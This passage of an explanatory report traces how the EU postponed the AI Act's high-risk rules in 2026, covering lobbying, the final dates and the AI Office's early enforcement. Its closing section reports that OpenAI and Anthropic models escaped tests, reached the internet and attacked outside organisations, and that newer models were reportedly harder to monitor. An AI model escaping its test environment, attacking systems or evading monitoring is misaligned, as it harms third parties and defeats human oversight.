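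Caroli also asked why the Commission had not proposed a separate "quick fix" to the dates, which Parliament and Council might have passed in a couple of months. By putting the postponement into a larger package, the Commission risked missing August 2026, in which case the original rules would have started to apply and then stopped again. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association that wanted the delay, also objected to the combination. It argued in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that the urgent postponement would rush legislators through substantive changes that deserved more scrutiny. Late standards explain why the Commission wanted new dates, but not everything it attached to them, such as ending the duty to register systems whose providers had concluded that they were not high-risk after all.

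The Commission made no separate impact assessment, although the 43 organisations that wrote to it on 9 July had asked for one. It described the amendments as "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options "that could meaningfully be tested and compared". The claim about options is hard to accept for the high-risk dates, because the Commission could have proposed fixed dates without a trigger, as CCIA Europe later recommended. Its December presentation even included a slide on why it had not. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment whenever it has a choice between alternatives. Instead, the Commission published a staff working document with estimates of what companies would save, including between €68 million and €204 million from the new high-risk timeline.

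### Lobbying and pressure from Washington

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl gave a different explanation in January 2026. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the text of the omnibus with the positions of technology companies and their associations. CCIA Europe had asked for a delay until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards became available. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the same interval for the high-risk rules, counted from the publication of the standards. Meta wanted to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement, then reform the Act. The two groups also reported that the digital industry's yearly lobbying spending had risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. They concluded that a year-long campaign by the industry and the Trump administration "has clearly paid off".

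Their comparison shows that large companies asked for a delay linked to standards and that the Commission proposed one, but it cannot show that the Commission acted because they asked. The lobbyists mainly argued that the standards were late, which was true, and officials could have reached the same conclusion without the lobbying. The spending figures cover all the industry's lobbying, not only its lobbying on this decision.

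The companies also did not get all they wanted. Annex III systems would have had six months after the confirmation instead of twelve, with a final date even if the standards did not exist, and the GPAI rules stayed in force. The registration duty is a more telling comparison, because DIGITALEUROPE had asked the Commission to abolish it and the late standards gave no reason to do so.

Many others besides large American companies wanted a delay, including the small firms in the DIGITAL SME Alliance. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2025) welcomed the postponement as one of its long-standing demands, and France and Germany supported it. According to Niestadt, several business representatives used the Commission's autumn consultation to ask for a new high-risk timeline, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one. Smaller firms were divided, as the small and medium-sized companies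 that responded asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

President Trump threatened in August to impose tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. In November a senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington over changes to its digital rules, including the AI Act. The newspaper also reported that officials feared provoking the White House could lead to a trade war or the loss of American intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. When a reporter asked Regnier on 7 November about US pressure, he replied that the EU listened to concerns but that it was not for a third country to decide on its laws.

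Both accounts can be true, since the EU can consult a foreign government and still make its own decision. The public record shows that the EU was in contact with the US government and had a strong motive to avoid a quarrel, but it contains no American request for this particular postponement. The US government's criticisms that spring had been about the GPAI code, and the Commission did not change the GPAI dates. American pressure may have made the Commission keener on simplification in general, but there is little evidence that it determined which rules the Commission proposed to delay.

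### What was under way on 4 July

The Commission's memorandum gives a partial history of the proposal. Between April and July 2025, the Commission held three consultations on other digital policies, each with questions about simplification. In June it also discussed the simplification package with member states in Council working parties. It did not open a consultation on the whole package until 16 September, the day of Draghi's speech.

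Work on the omnibus had therefore begun before Regnier ruled out a pause. But the memorandum does not mention any drafting of new high-risk dates before July, and neither does any released document that has come to light. The leaked draft suggests that the Commission had not settled on a postponement by 4 July, because the text circulating four months later still had no dates for one. It seems more likely that officials were keeping the option open, as Virkkunen's interview and MLex's reports had already suggested, than that they had secretly planned a delay.

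In its report on the Financial Times story, TechInformed contrasted the new position with the Commission's position in July, when it had "publicly rejected calls for a pause" and described the deadlines as legally binding. The contrast was fair, because August 2026 was one of the deadlines Regnier had listed. Reuters presented the proposal as a response to the industry, with "after Big Tech pushback" in the headline of *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (Mukherjee and Meijer, 2025).

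Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) overstated the news, since the Commission had only proposed a delay. August 2026 remained the legal deadline until Parliament and Council agreed to change it, as Regnier had said in July. In December, William Fry advised its clients to keep preparing for the high-risk rules because it was not clear that the omnibus would pass.

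## What the 2026 law postponed and what it left in place

When the Commission made its proposal in November 2025, Parliament and the Council had about eight and a half months before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March. A negotiating round failed in late April, but the two sides reached agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council adopted it on 29 June.

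The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old high-risk deadline. EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August, but legislators cut the wait to three days "as a matter of urgency". Otherwise, the high-risk rules would have applied for eleven days and then stopped, much as Caroli had warned.

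### Fixed dates instead of a trigger

Parliament and Council dropped the Commission's plan to tie the start of the high-risk rules to a confirmation that standards or other aids were available, and kept only the final dates in that plan. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than under the original Act. Those for Annex I systems apply from 2 August 2028, 12 months later.

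The main argument for fixed dates was legal certainty. Under the trigger, the provider of a hiring tool might have had only six months' notice of its deadline. *The Digital Omnibus isn't a way to just buy time*, a blog post by the compliance company VinciWorks, reported that a draft opinion from Parliament's legal affairs committee put certainty ahead of flexibility. Legislators wrote in recital 40 of the regulation that they wanted to "avoid further delays" and that the Commission should have guidance, standards and other support ready "in due time". If the standards are late again, the rules will start without them unless Parliament and Council pass another law.

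By fixing the dates, the law also gave companies the longest delay that the Commission's proposal would have allowed. Under the proposal, the hiring tool's provider might have had to comply from July 2027 if standards were ready at the end of 2026. It now has until December 2027, regardless of when the standards are ready.

Legislators gave the same reasons as the Commission for the postponement. In recital 2 they blamed late standards and late national arrangements for "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". In recital 40 they added that the delays could "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the high-risk rules. Neither reason was relevant to the GPAI obligations, which had applied for almost a year.

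| Obligation | Original date | With the two-year delay companies sought in July 2025 | Date in the final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Not requested | 2 February 2025 |
| GPAI obligations | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Annex III high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I high-risk systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2028 |
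| Machine-readable marking of AI output: systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Not requested | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output: newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Not requested | 2 August 2026 |
| Other transparency obligations | 2 August 2026 | Not requested | 2 August 2026 |
| A national regulatory sandbox (supervised testing scheme) in every member state | 2 August 2026 | Not requested | 2 August 2027 |
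| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | Not requested | 2 December 2026 |

The August 2029 date for Annex I systems is based on the initiative's own account of its request. By that account, the signatories got two-thirds of the delay they asked for on Annex III systems, half on Annex I systems and none on GPAI models.

The Commission had proposed giving existing systems six months, until 2 February 2027, to comply with the marking requirement, but legislators allowed only four. An image generator launched in the EU on 3 August 2026 got no extra time and had to mark its output from the first day.

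### Changes other than the dates

The 2026 law delayed only part of the AI Act. The rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and most of the transparency rules kept their dates, and legislators added two prohibitions. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

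A provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such material, as with "nudification" apps. The ban also covers a general-purpose image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards such as filters or training the model to refuse. Deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, break the rule only if they intentionally use a system to make the material.

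Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model or on one from the same corporate group, and for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority generally supervises one that a start-up builds on OpenAI's model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

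The 2026 law lightened some duties. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Legislators took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. But they kept the duty to register systems judged not to be high-risk, which the Commission and DIGITALEUROPE had wanted to abolish, though they shortened the form.

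### Judgements on the law

DIGITALEUROPE had called the omnibus "a necessary pause" while it was under discussion, and the final dates gave companies the full delay on offer. Critics were more concerned about products sold in the meantime. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) warned in April that the postponement could leave some of the most sensitive systems "permanently outside its oversight", because the Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin.

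The final text confirms much of that concern. According to recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can go on selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. A company that sells a CV-screening tool to its first customer in November 2027 can therefore offer the same tool to others in 2028 and later. The exemption does not cover prohibited practices, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A significant change in a system's design also ends the exemption, and because software changes often, the exemption's scope will depend heavily on which changes count as significant.

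The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 1 September 2026) that the Act's main problems lie in its design, and that the Omnibus prolongs uncertainty by postponing deadlines without fixing those problems. The standards have to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so one that suits hospitals may mean little to a police force. Few of the bodies that assess products are qualified to do so under several EU laws at once. The Act also presumes that a GPAI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that Raposo thinks only a few leading developers can apply with confidence.

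Raposo criticises the Act for overregulation and is not asking for stricter rules. In the article, Raposo argues that complicated law favours companies with enough lawyers and money to handle it, and does not protect fundamental rights. Raposo nevertheless praised the ban on non-consensual intimate imagery as "a good rule" aimed at a specific problem. The Good Lobby, a civil-society organisation, also welcomed the ban that month, and said the real test was whether Brussels would use the extra time to make the Act work for those without large resources.

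The argument is weakest on the missing standards, because time could solve that problem. The standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026, and if they succeed, companies will have most of a year to apply the standards before the Annex III rules begin. Legislators also made some substantive changes. They told the Commission to request standards that would let companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety laws together, and they created a single application for bodies that want to assess products under both. Raposo acknowledged the single application but doubted that enough qualified bodies would come forward. The objection still holds for the breadth of the standards and the computing threshold, because the new law changed neither.

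### Supervision of GPAI models since August 2026

While the omnibus was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that delaying the high-risk rules would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over GPAI providers. Those powers began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

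The AI Office had few people for the work. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. A Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision alone by 2030. The July law required "adequate resources" for the office but left the amount to the normal budget procedure.

The European Commission had said that informal compliance dialogues would remain its "first tool of choice" after August, with formal powers in reserve. It began using those powers within weeks, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to more than 30 GPAI providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler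 leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler described the earlier supervision as very cooperative and called the requests the end of "the grace period".

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before it gained its powers. OpenAI had disclosed that month that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

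Regnier was again the spokesperson when a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents at the Commission's daily briefing on 11 September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his reply from the news agency AFP: "The AI Act is fully enforced." Regnier also said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. "Fully enforced" was too broad, because the high-risk rules had moved to 2027 and 2028 less than two months earlier. It was more accurate for GPAI models, which the question was about, although models from before August 2025 still had until August 2027 to comply.

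In October the Commission formally demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

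On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers that report and includes a spokesperson's statement that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules for general-purpose AI can be fined up to 3% of its annual turnover.

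Any such case could be difficult to win. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had already questioned in October whether the law extended that far.

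In November the Commission was still preparing for the new high-risk dates. According to Uuk, it was consulting on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers of Annex III systems must carry out from 2 December 2027. The Advisory Forum, which civil-society groups had asked the Commission in July 2025 to set up, held its second meeting that month. Three organisations, joined by two MEPs and several researchers, also wrote to EU leaders calling for full enforcement of the GPAI rules, including fines and the removal of models from the market if necessary.
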